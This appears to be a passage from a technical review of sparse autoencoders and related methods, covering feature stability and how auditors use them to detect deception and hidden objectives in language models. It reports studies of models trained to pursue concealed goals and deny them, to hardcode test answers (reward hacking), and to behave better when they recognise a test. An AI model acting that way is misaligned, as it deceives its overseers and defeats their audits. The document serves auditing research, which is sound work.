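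The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Suppose a parent p has three children c₁, c₂ and c₃, as in the artificial tree, and all strengths are equal. If the first group has only one atom for this family, the error is smallest when that atom is roughly p + 0.2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃). To rebuild p + c₁, a later atom must then add c₁ and remove the unwanted parts of c₂ and c₃. The atoms for siblings therefore point partly away from one another, which would explain the Matryoshka SAEs' results in that experiment. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka design to reduce the problem.

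Matryoshka training and greedy selection seem compatible. After the Gemma test, the SynthSAEBench co-author suggested a Matryoshka MP-SAE as a possible solution to absorption, but nobody appears to have published results for one. The search could choose its first atoms from a small, general group and only then use the whole dictionary. Given p + c, it would have to take p first, leaving c for a more specific atom, so it would work from general to specific, as the MP-SAE's proponents intended. But it could no longer start with whichever atom fits best, and it would probably lose some of the MP-SAE's advantage in reconstruction.

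## Do the same features return when training is repeated?

The absorption tests, like most of the earlier comparisons, examined one trained dictionary at a time. If a second training run produced different features, a finding about one latent might not survive it. Researchers call several things "stability", and evidence for one says little about the others:

- **Repeated training:** do two runs on the same activations learn the same dictionary?
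- **Changed inference:** do two methods, such as an SAE encoder and matching pursuit, give the same code with the same dictionary?
- **Changed input:** does a small change in an activation change its code only a little?

Google DeepMind's encoder swap is partial evidence of what changing the inference method does. The two methods agreed on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones.

With a fixed dictionary, an SAE encoder and matching pursuit each return the same code every time they receive the same activation, apart from rounding errors that could change how an exact tie is broken. Repeating the training can still change the features, because the random seed sets the starting weights for dictionary learning, and gradient descent can produce different dictionaries from different starting weights. Matching pursuit searches afresh for each input, but this does not remove the dependence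 on the seed.

### Near-ties in greedy selection

Greedy selection adds its own instability when the input changes slightly. Take four atoms in a plane, a = (0.8, 0.6), b = (0.6, −0.8), c = (0.8, −0.6) and d = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation x = (1, 0.01). Atom a scores 0.806 and atom c scores 0.794, so matching pursuit selects a. The remainder is exactly 0.592 times b, so it then selects b and stops. For the activation (1, −0.01), which differs from x by 2% of its length, c scores slightly higher than a, so matching pursuit selects c and then d.

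| Method | Code for (1, 0.01) | Code for (1, −0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, two steps | a 0.806, b 0.592 | c 0.806, d 0.592 |
| Tied TopK encoder, k = 2 | a 0.806, c 0.794 | a 0.794, c 0.806 |
| L1 minimum, very small λ | a 0.633, c 0.617 | a 0.617, c 0.633 |

The two greedy codes share no atoms, yet both reconstruct their activations perfectly, so variance explained would not reveal the switch. The switch would still occur if the two inputs were closer together, as long as they stayed on opposite sides of the tie. Orthogonal matching pursuit behaves the same way. The L1 solution hardly changes between the two inputs, so the fragility comes from committing to one atom at a time rather than from per-input inference itself.

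In a one-pass encoder, a latent close to its threshold can also switch on or off after a tiny change, but if the encoder is ReLU or JumpReLU, this affects only that latent. In a greedy search, an early switch changes the residual used in every later step.

Near-ties cause trouble when the tied atoms partly overlap, as a and c do with a cosine of 0.28. If the atoms are almost parallel, subtracting either one leaves nearly the same residual. If they are orthogonal and both present, the search takes the other one next and arrives at the same code. Harmful near-ties may be more common in MP-SAEs than in other SAEs, because MP-SAE dictionaries contain more overlapping atoms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that greedy selection may be brittle under extreme noise, though it found that existing SAEs fail there too. A simple way to measure the problem would be to add a little noise to real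 activations and count how many selected atoms change.

### Matching features between two runs

The atoms of a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run may not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers therefore match atoms across runs one-to-one by cosine similarity, as they do for the MCC, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute cosines over all pairs. This is an MCC computed against a second learned dictionary instead of the true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count shared latents instead. They match the latents once by atoms and once by encoder directions. A latent is shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

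The pairing method seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) matched each atom to its nearest neighbour, even if several atoms shared a partner. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

The share of features that return depends heavily on what counts as a match. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions would practically never be that close, but about half of one atom's squared length is still at right angles to the other. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits from three random seeds. With one common training recipe, 48% of the latents had an atom with a cosine above 0.7 to an atom in another run. Only 1.7% matched under a stricter rule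 that also requires the encoder directions to agree.

There is some evidence that pairs of latents with higher cosine similarity are also closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

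### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

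Training more SAEs recovers the missing features only slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words.

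Song and colleagues got more optimistic results with TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, which had 16,384 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. The matched cosine averaged 0.80 over three runs. This is compatible with the 42%, because the average can be that high even if a large minority of latents fail a strict test. The SAEs were also half as wide, and Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times.

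A feature that doesn't return when training is repeated may still be correct. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on artificial data with only 80 true features. The atoms matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched the atoms from other runs at only 0.77. Because there were more atoms than features, each run could represent some features more than once, and different runs duplicated different features.

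The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs ahead of the others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues for ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated, for each latent, how often a similar atom appears in another run. They called a latent stable if this happened in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it happened in at most 5%. These are their results for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

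| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most consistent but explained the least variance. The consistency ranking held at every matching threshold Gerasimov and colleagues tried. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that seldom fired, and these pulled down the average, which may explain the difference.

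### What the unstable features are like

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment, far more than the other studies used. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

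To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, the researchers switched off random sets of each. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents fire less. Switching off the unstable sets still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. These results are averages over random sets, so they don't rule out a rare unstable latent that matters a great deal on a few inputs.

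Unstable latents also had some structure. Their atoms were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main directions found in one run also described the unstable atoms of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different atoms within the same subspace. They reproduced this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features returned in almost every run, but those in the plane returned in only about a quarter of runs, even though the SAEs found roughly the right plane.

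In GPT-2 itself, the subspace has many more dimensions than a plane. The effective number of dimensions for unstable atoms was about 60% of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in this subspace is far less useful than knowing its direction.

More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A control experiment with an untrained, randomly initialized GPT-2 shows why repeated runs are useful. SAEs trained on its activations had few stable latents, yet many of their latents still received high automatic interpretability scores.

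### Similar scores from different features

SAEs can score similarly on benchmarks while sharing few features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction and single-latent probing, but only 2.2% of the latents counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. After 50 million tokens, the share was 28.9%.

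The looser criterion again gives a much higher figure. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but most of these partners weren't close. For example, one latent for medical terms was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

This experiment varied the amount of data rather than the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the two features have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope SAEs. They suspect that using one seed for all of them helped an earlier study match features between layers.

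Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND's scores vary little between seeds, but this doesn't show that BeFOND finds the same features each time. A probing benchmark selects the best latent for each concept separately in every dictionary, so different latents can get the same score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction. It also advises researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several, not as the true features.

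### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook tried to make training more consistent by adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The improvement is smaller in absolute terms, because the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. In the SAE with 40 active latents per input, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, and 35% of those is about 600, compared with about 330 for 2% of the full dictionary. The number of reproducible latents therefore roughly doubled, while the number of irreproducible ones fell sharply. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

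They also report that adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the model's text as expected in 13.0% of attempts for the penalized SAE and 6.3% for the SAE without the penalty. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE were left out because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8%.

### Dictionaries anchored to data

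A more direct remedy is to restrict where atoms can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each atom from actual activations. They first summarize the training data as 32,000 cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on. Each atom is then

d = Σ wᵢcᵢ + v, with all wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

The relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) forms each atom by adding a correction v to a weighted average of cluster centres. The average can't point in a direction far from the data, and v has limited length, so the atom can deviate only slightly from the average. RA-SAE learns the weights and corrections but keeps an ordinary TopK encoder.

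Fel and colleagues compared it with other SAEs and with two forms of matrix factorization (NMF), which optimize the codes directly instead of learning an encoder. Each method learned 2,000 atoms from activations of the image model DINOv2. Consistency is the average matched cosine over four runs.

| Method | Codes | Atoms built from data | Variance explained | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | learned encoder | no | 89.5% | 0.542 |
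| ReLU SAE with L1 | learned encoder | no | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | optimized | no | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | optimized | yes | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | learned encoder | yes | 89.3% | 0.927 |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing the consistency of learned encoders and per-input methods. It doesn't settle the question, because neither NMF method is greedy and both reconstruct much worse, and a dictionary that captures only the largest patterns in the data should be easier to reproduce. Comparing the TopK SAE with the RA-SAE is more useful, because they have the same kind of encoder and reconstruct almost equally well but differ greatly in consistency. A one-pass encoder therefore doesn't by itself make a dictionary irreproducible.

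The figure of 0.927 may overstate the RA-SAE's consistency, however. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, the atoms start out as cluster centres rather than random directions. If the four runs shared one set of centres, they also started from the same dictionary. The three most consistent methods also had some nearly identical atoms, which makes a close match easier to find. A useful baseline would be the average cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour within the same dictionary.

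Anchoring improved object identification as well as agreement between runs. On images assembled from four known objects, single RA-SAE latents identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, versus about 82% for TopK SAEs. Whether anchoring suits language models is less clear, because atoms built from their activations may mix several features.

ITDA uses stored activations as atoms. It has no random weights, so with the same initial atoms, the same model and the same data in the same order, it would build the same dictionary every time. Such repeatability is easy to achieve and is little evidence that the atoms are right. The order of the data may matter a lot, because ITDA adds an activation to the dictionary only if the existing atoms can't reconstruct it. Leask and colleagues suspect this but didn't measure it.

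Measured by shared tokens, the dictionaries of separately trained copies of GPT-2 overlapped by 56% to 59%, so dictionaries of equal size would share almost three quarters of their atoms. That is high for models with different weights. But the dictionaries of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium also overlapped by 46% to 47%, so much of the agreement probably comes from the texts and the procedure. These comparisons don't measure how much two ITDA runs on the same model would agree if the data changed.

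### Would a greedy method be more consistent?

None of these studies measures the overlap between MP-SAEs trained from different seeds on a real model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* offers a little evidence from an artificial hierarchy. The four MP-SAE runs shown without overlap between siblings all agreed, while two of the four Matryoshka runs failed. But that test involved no superposition, which removes most of the difficulty.

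Theory gives some reason to expect better inference to help. Song and colleagues use a classical theorem on when sparse data determine a dictionary. If no two codes with at most k active atoms produce the same activation, and the data contain enough different combinations of atoms, then any two dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly with k atoms are the same, up to the order and scaling of their atoms. They argue that TopK training pushes towards these conditions. As part of this argument, they want the encoder to recover every sparse code f exactly from the activation Df.

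O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot recover the optimal sparse codes under superposition, although a greedy search can for some dictionaries. Song and colleagues list as an open question how this shortfall, called the amortization gap, affects consistency, meaning whether repeated training finds the same features.

The theorem is a weak guide to practice, though. The number of examples it requires is k times the square of the number of possible supports. For 16 atoms with three active, that is about 940,000, but Song and colleagues got a consistency of about 0.97 at this size with 50,000. For a dictionary of realistic size, the number is astronomical. The theorem also assumes zero error, which real SAEs never reach.

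However, other evidence suggests that MP-SAEs may be less consistent between runs. Among the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 improved the reconstruction but more than doubled the share of unstable latents, from 5.3% to 11.8%. If an MP-SAE's late steps fit noise, as they seemed to on artificial data, the atoms they shape would probably differ from run to run. Near-ties between atoms could also make runs differ, because a small difference in score at an early step determines which atoms the gradient updates. I would tentatively guess that current MP-SAEs are less consistent than BatchTopK SAEs.

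One could test this by training several MP-SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs from different seeds on the same activations. At the speeds reported for Gemma-2-2B, training five MP-SAEs with a fixed 85 steps would take less than two days on one H100. Because an MP-SAE has no encoder directions, the comparison would have to match only atoms for both methods. Requiring the BatchTopK SAEs' encoder directions to match as well would hold them to a stricter standard.

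## What an auditor can claim about safety-relevant features

An alignment audit investigates an AI model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or pursuing a concealed goal. Auditors who decompose the model's activations into features can make four kinds of claim about those features, and each kind has different requirements for the dictionary and the inference method.

| Claim | What the dictionary needs | What the inference must do | Main risk with a one-pass encoder | Main risk with matching pursuit |
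|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is present on this input | an atom for it | activate the atom only when the feature is there | overlap with other active features sets it off | the search uses it to rebuild a feature that has no atom |
| The feature is absent from this input | atoms for every form it takes | find it whenever it occurs | the latent stays below its threshold | an overlapping atom, chosen earlier, takes its share |
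| The feature causes the behaviour | an atom that points along this feature only | give the right coefficient, if the auditor wants to remove the feature | overlap distorts the coefficient | the atoms chosen first get inflated coefficients |
| Another auditor would find the same | atoms that return when training is repeated | give nearly the same code after a small change | latents close to their threshold | near-ties early in the search |

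All four claims also depend on the feature's label, which a person or a language model guessed from examples and which neither method checks.

### Claiming that a feature is present

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires strongly while a model reports the result of a calculation. The strong activation doesn't show that the label is right for this input. The auditor can test the label by collecting other inputs on which the latent fires about as strongly, mixing them with inputs on which it doesn't fire, and having someone judge which inputs involve deception without seeing the activations.

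Running a greedy search on the same activation can usually reveal whether a latent fired only because it overlaps with a stronger feature. But the search may also select the deception atom as a substitute for a feature the dictionary lacks. Agreement between the encoder and the search therefore makes interference less likely, but it isn't evidence that the label is correct, because both used the same atom.

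A correctly labelled feature may also reflect only the topic of a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents that someone is testing it. The tool used, which translates activations into text, flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A deception latent could fire on a crime novel for the same reason, so an auditor needs to test it on texts about lying as well as on lies.

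### Claiming that a feature is absent

A silent latent is weaker evidence than an active one. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little." How little depends on three numbers. Let b be the base rate, the share of tokens on which the feature is really present. Let r be the latent's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of tokens without the feature on which it fires anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives

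P(present | silent) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose a deception feature is present on 1% of a million tokens, and a latent detects it with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The latent misses 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens that have the feature and is correctly inactive on 980,100 tokens that lack it. An inactive latent therefore lowers the probability of deception on a token from 1% to about 0.2%, but most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate. If the auditor already has reason for suspicion, such as the model having misreported a tool's output, the starting probability might be 30%, and an inactive latent would lower it to about 8%.

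| Recall | Probability left, starting from 1% | Probability left, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 23% |

(The latent also fires on 17,900 tokens in this example, and only 45% of those have the feature, so a presence claim based on a single firing would be wrong more often than right.)

Recall is hard to know. Auditors can measure it on labelled examples, such as lies they instructed a model to tell, but the deception they worry about may look different. Absorption makes this worse because it can stop a general latent from firing on exactly the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific one. An average recall of 0.8 may then reflect nearly perfect detection of most lies and no detection of a few kinds.

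For the same reason, a latent's inactivity across many tokens is weaker evidence against deception than it looks. If a deceptive answer has 20 relevant tokens and the latent misses each independently with probability 0.2, the chance of missing all 20 is about one in a hundred trillion. But if the dictionary has no usable atom for this kind of deception, the latent will miss all 20. If the chance of that is 10% and the auditor's initial probability of deception is 30%, checking more tokens can't lower that probability below about 4%.

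The strength of a claim about a model's behaviour in general also depends on how much computation the method needs per token. If an auditor checks n independently drawn tokens with a method of recall r and confirms no case of the feature, then with 95% confidence the feature occurs on at most about 3/(nr) of tokens. For an encoder with a recall of 0.8, a million tokens give a limit of about 4 per million. With the same computation, an 85-step search could cover roughly 12,000 tokens, and even with perfect recall its limit would be about 255 per million. An encoder that misses one case in five can therefore support a much stronger claim about rare events than a search that misses none. This holds only if the measured recall applies to the kind of deception in question. If the encoder's latent never detects that kind, checking more tokens does not limit how often it could occur.

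Auditors also miss features when they examine only some of the tokens. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model discovers an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations at 50 random tokens of each response and found evaluation awareness less often than the model had stated it in writing. The statement took up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to it showed no sign of awareness. An auditor who samples tokens has to count these misses when estimating recall.

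### Claiming that a feature causes the behaviour

A feature can be present during bad behaviour without contributing to it, so a causal claim needs an intervention. OpenAI researchers used SAE latents in two stages to study a misaligned model. They first sampled 35 pairs of completions, each pair containing an aligned and a misaligned response to the same prompt. They estimated how much each latent contributed to each completion and selected the 100 latents whose contributions differed most between the aligned and misaligned completions. Many of these latents were related to misalignment; the words closest to their directions included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". In the second stage, the researchers tested whether the latents affected the behaviour.

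That separate test matters because a dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, and with only 35 pairs, some would rank high by chance. Others would rank high because they respond to misaligned text after the model has begun to write it. A fair test also needs a control, such as the same intervention on random latents of similar strength.

Inference matters more for removing a feature than for adding one. To add a feature, the auditor needs only its atom. To remove it, the auditor subtracts the atom times its coefficient, so any error in the coefficient becomes an error in the edit. When two active atoms overlap positively, both a tied encoder and plain matching pursuit overstate the stronger feature, and subtracting the overstated amount also removes part of the weaker one. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this if it has chosen the right atoms. Among the methods with results on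 language models, BeFOND has the best evidence for clean interventions, which comes from the RAVEL test, and MP-SAEs have no comparable evidence.

An auditor who changes one latent at one layer and sees no effect hasn't shown that the feature plays no part in the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a representation of the planned rhyme "rabbit" while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. They changed it towards "mouse", but the rhyme changed only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or may be spread over several tokens.

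### Claiming that another auditor would find the same

A second auditor who uses the same published dictionary will easily agree with the first, so their agreement is weak evidence. A more useful test is whether the feature returns in a dictionary trained from a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each latent's chance of returning from 95 other runs, but few auditors have the resources to train that many. Fewer runs can still give a lower bound. If a feature returns in all of five further runs, then with 95% confidence its chance of returning is at least 55%. Ten out of ten would raise this bound to 74%.

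Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features that recurred often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary ones and did about as well on SAEBench. An audit team could use such a pooled dictionary as a shared reference. But it leaves out features that rarely recur, which may include a rare one that matters for safety, so it would support claims that a feature is present better than claims that a feature is absent.

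Using the model's own neurons avoids the problem of seeds, because every auditor of the same model gets the same neurons. Auditors can still choose different neurons or label them differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

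### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of SAEs in an audit, a game in which one group trains a model with a known problem and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The model's training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the language model to act on 47 of them while hiding that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

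The game doesn't show that the winning teams needed SAEs. To measure what each tool adds, researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so its win rates may be lower in a new case.

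Later work showed how much the SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose data left out the invented documents. They then gave a newer agent an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE did not reliably improve the agent's win rate in any configuration. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases.

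The dictionary lacked an atom for the relevant concept. An auditor who took its inactive latents as evidence that the concept was absent from the model would have cleared a model built to be misaligned. Matching pursuit on the same dictionary couldn't have found the concept either. It might have left an unusual residual, but nobody has tested this.

### A broader benchmark

AuditBench covers many more cases, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the models through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviours, then trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses.

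With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Their clearest success was on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Several other tools reached 14 or 15 on the same model.

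Some failures were unrelated to the quality of the sparse code. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its programs. The SAE correctly showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better search might have produced a cleaner list of features without changing this outcome.

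The tool also used only 50 generic prompts, so a behaviour that appears only in special situations may never have been active, and no method can extract a feature from an activation that doesn't contain it. It discarded tokens whose top features had no common theme, since these were probably noise, but this could remove a token on which one worrying latent fired among unrelated ones. The SAEs came from a public release for the original Llama, so they might have had no atom for something that fine-tuning introduced.

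AuditBench may also be easier than a real audit. Its behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces in activations. Problems that arise gradually during a large training run may be more diffuse.

### Probes trained on labelled examples

When auditors already know what they are looking for, they can train a probe on labelled activations instead of searching a dictionary for the right latent. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes on SAE latents did, especially for kinds of requests absent from training. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. By December 2025, it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

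Kantamneni and colleagues also found in 2025 that linear probes beat SAEs at classifying texts unlike those in the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept this result but attribute it to the SAEs' poor codes, not to sparse coding as such. They also warn that a probe that is perfect on familiar combinations of features can fail on new ones, because under superposition, a concept that a straight boundary separates in the true code may need a curved boundary in the activations. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence so far comes mainly from artificial data.

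Probes are the better default for monitoring a known problem. They need one dot product per token, which takes even less compute than an SAE, and an auditor can measure their recall directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and presents the probes as a way to detect it in real time and at scale.

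Probes don't help with problems that nobody has thought to label. Dictionaries are more useful for these problems, because an auditor can look through the features that fire and form a hypothesis. The quality of the sparse code also matters most here, since the auditor has no labelled set to check for false positives.

### Translating activations into text

Auditors have also used sparse features to examine models before release. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team. After noticing that the model sometimes recognised its safety tests, Anthropic's researchers used SAE features, among other methods, to find the internal signs of this recognition. They then repeated tests with those signs suppressed, and the model behaved worse in some cases. This supports the causal claim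 that part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

By 2026 Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this kind of work. An NLA resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse code. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the original activation. The NLAs in Fraser-Taliente et al. explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

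On Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA found evaluation awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. NLAs also did better than the SAE in the hidden-objective game. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the invented Oxford study even though it did not appear in the NLA's training text. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

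Text descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of atoms, but they often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that does not appear in the input, even when the general theme is right. Checking the reconstruction helps only a little. On average, deleting true statements from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single statement is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur over several tokens.

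Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that inspecting a model's activations directly has become more urgent because Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As a result, reading a model's output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to decompose networks completely to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months.

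Another 2026 result is a reason for caution about all these tools. Anthropic fellows built CHIVE, a pipeline that finds surprising behaviours and tests explanations for them by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of such edits no better than agents who read only the transcript. Even an accurate description of an activation can add nothing to what an auditor could learn from the text.

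### What the residual adds

Both methods leave a residual, but an SAE's residual mixes features that have no atom with features that have one but that the encoder missed or misestimated. A greedy search removes much of the encoder's error, so its residual is better evidence of what the dictionary lacks. The search also doesn't rely on an encoder fitted to past data, which helps when a new model or a new kind of input combines features in unfamiliar ways.

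The residual is informative only if the search stops early enough, because with enough steps a large dictionary can reconstruct almost anything. One possible rule is to stop when the best remaining atom explains no more of the residual than the best random atom would. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random atoms would explain about 0.75% of the residual's squared length. Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so an auditor should measure this threshold with a random dictionary instead of relying on the calculation. The rule would discard some weak but real features.

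An auditor who has a probe for deception can take the dot product of the residual with the probe's direction to check whether the chosen atoms failed to account for that direction. A large value would count against a claim that deception is absent. A small value is less useful because another atom may have absorbed the feature. In that case the reconstruction contains the feature and the residual does not, even though the general deception latent is inactive.

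### A proposed procedure

The encoder takes less compute than the search and has been tested much more. The search is more useful for examining a few activations closely. The following proposed procedure combines them, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before looking at the model's traffic, measure the latent's recall and false-alarm rate on labelled examples. Keep some kinds of example out of the selection of the latent, and report the recall on these separately.
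2. Run the encoder on every token, together with a probe if there are enough labels to train one.
3. Rerun the flagged tokens with a greedy search that refits its coefficients and uses the same dictionary. Do the same for a random sample of tokens that were not flagged. Add a little noise to each activation and see whether the chosen atoms change.
4. Repeat the important cases with a second dictionary, trained from another seed and preferably on data closer to the model's own training.
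5. Suppress the feature and compare the effect on behaviour with that of suppressing random features of similar strength.

The random sample in step 3 matters because rechecking only the flagged tokens can remove false alarms but cannot find misses. In the earlier example, a sample of 10,000 unflagged tokens would contain about 20 misses. The search would find only those for which the dictionary has a suitable atom, so the result would show how many misses the encoder caused, not the total number.

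The amount of computation would be moderate. Searching 17,900 flagged tokens and 10,000 others with 85 steps each takes about as much computation as 2.4 million encoder passes, plus the million passes for screening. Searching all the tokens would take the equivalent of about 85 million passes. If false alarms are the main worry, a few ISTA steps could replace the greedy search, since ISTA can deactivate an atom that the encoder activated by mistake.

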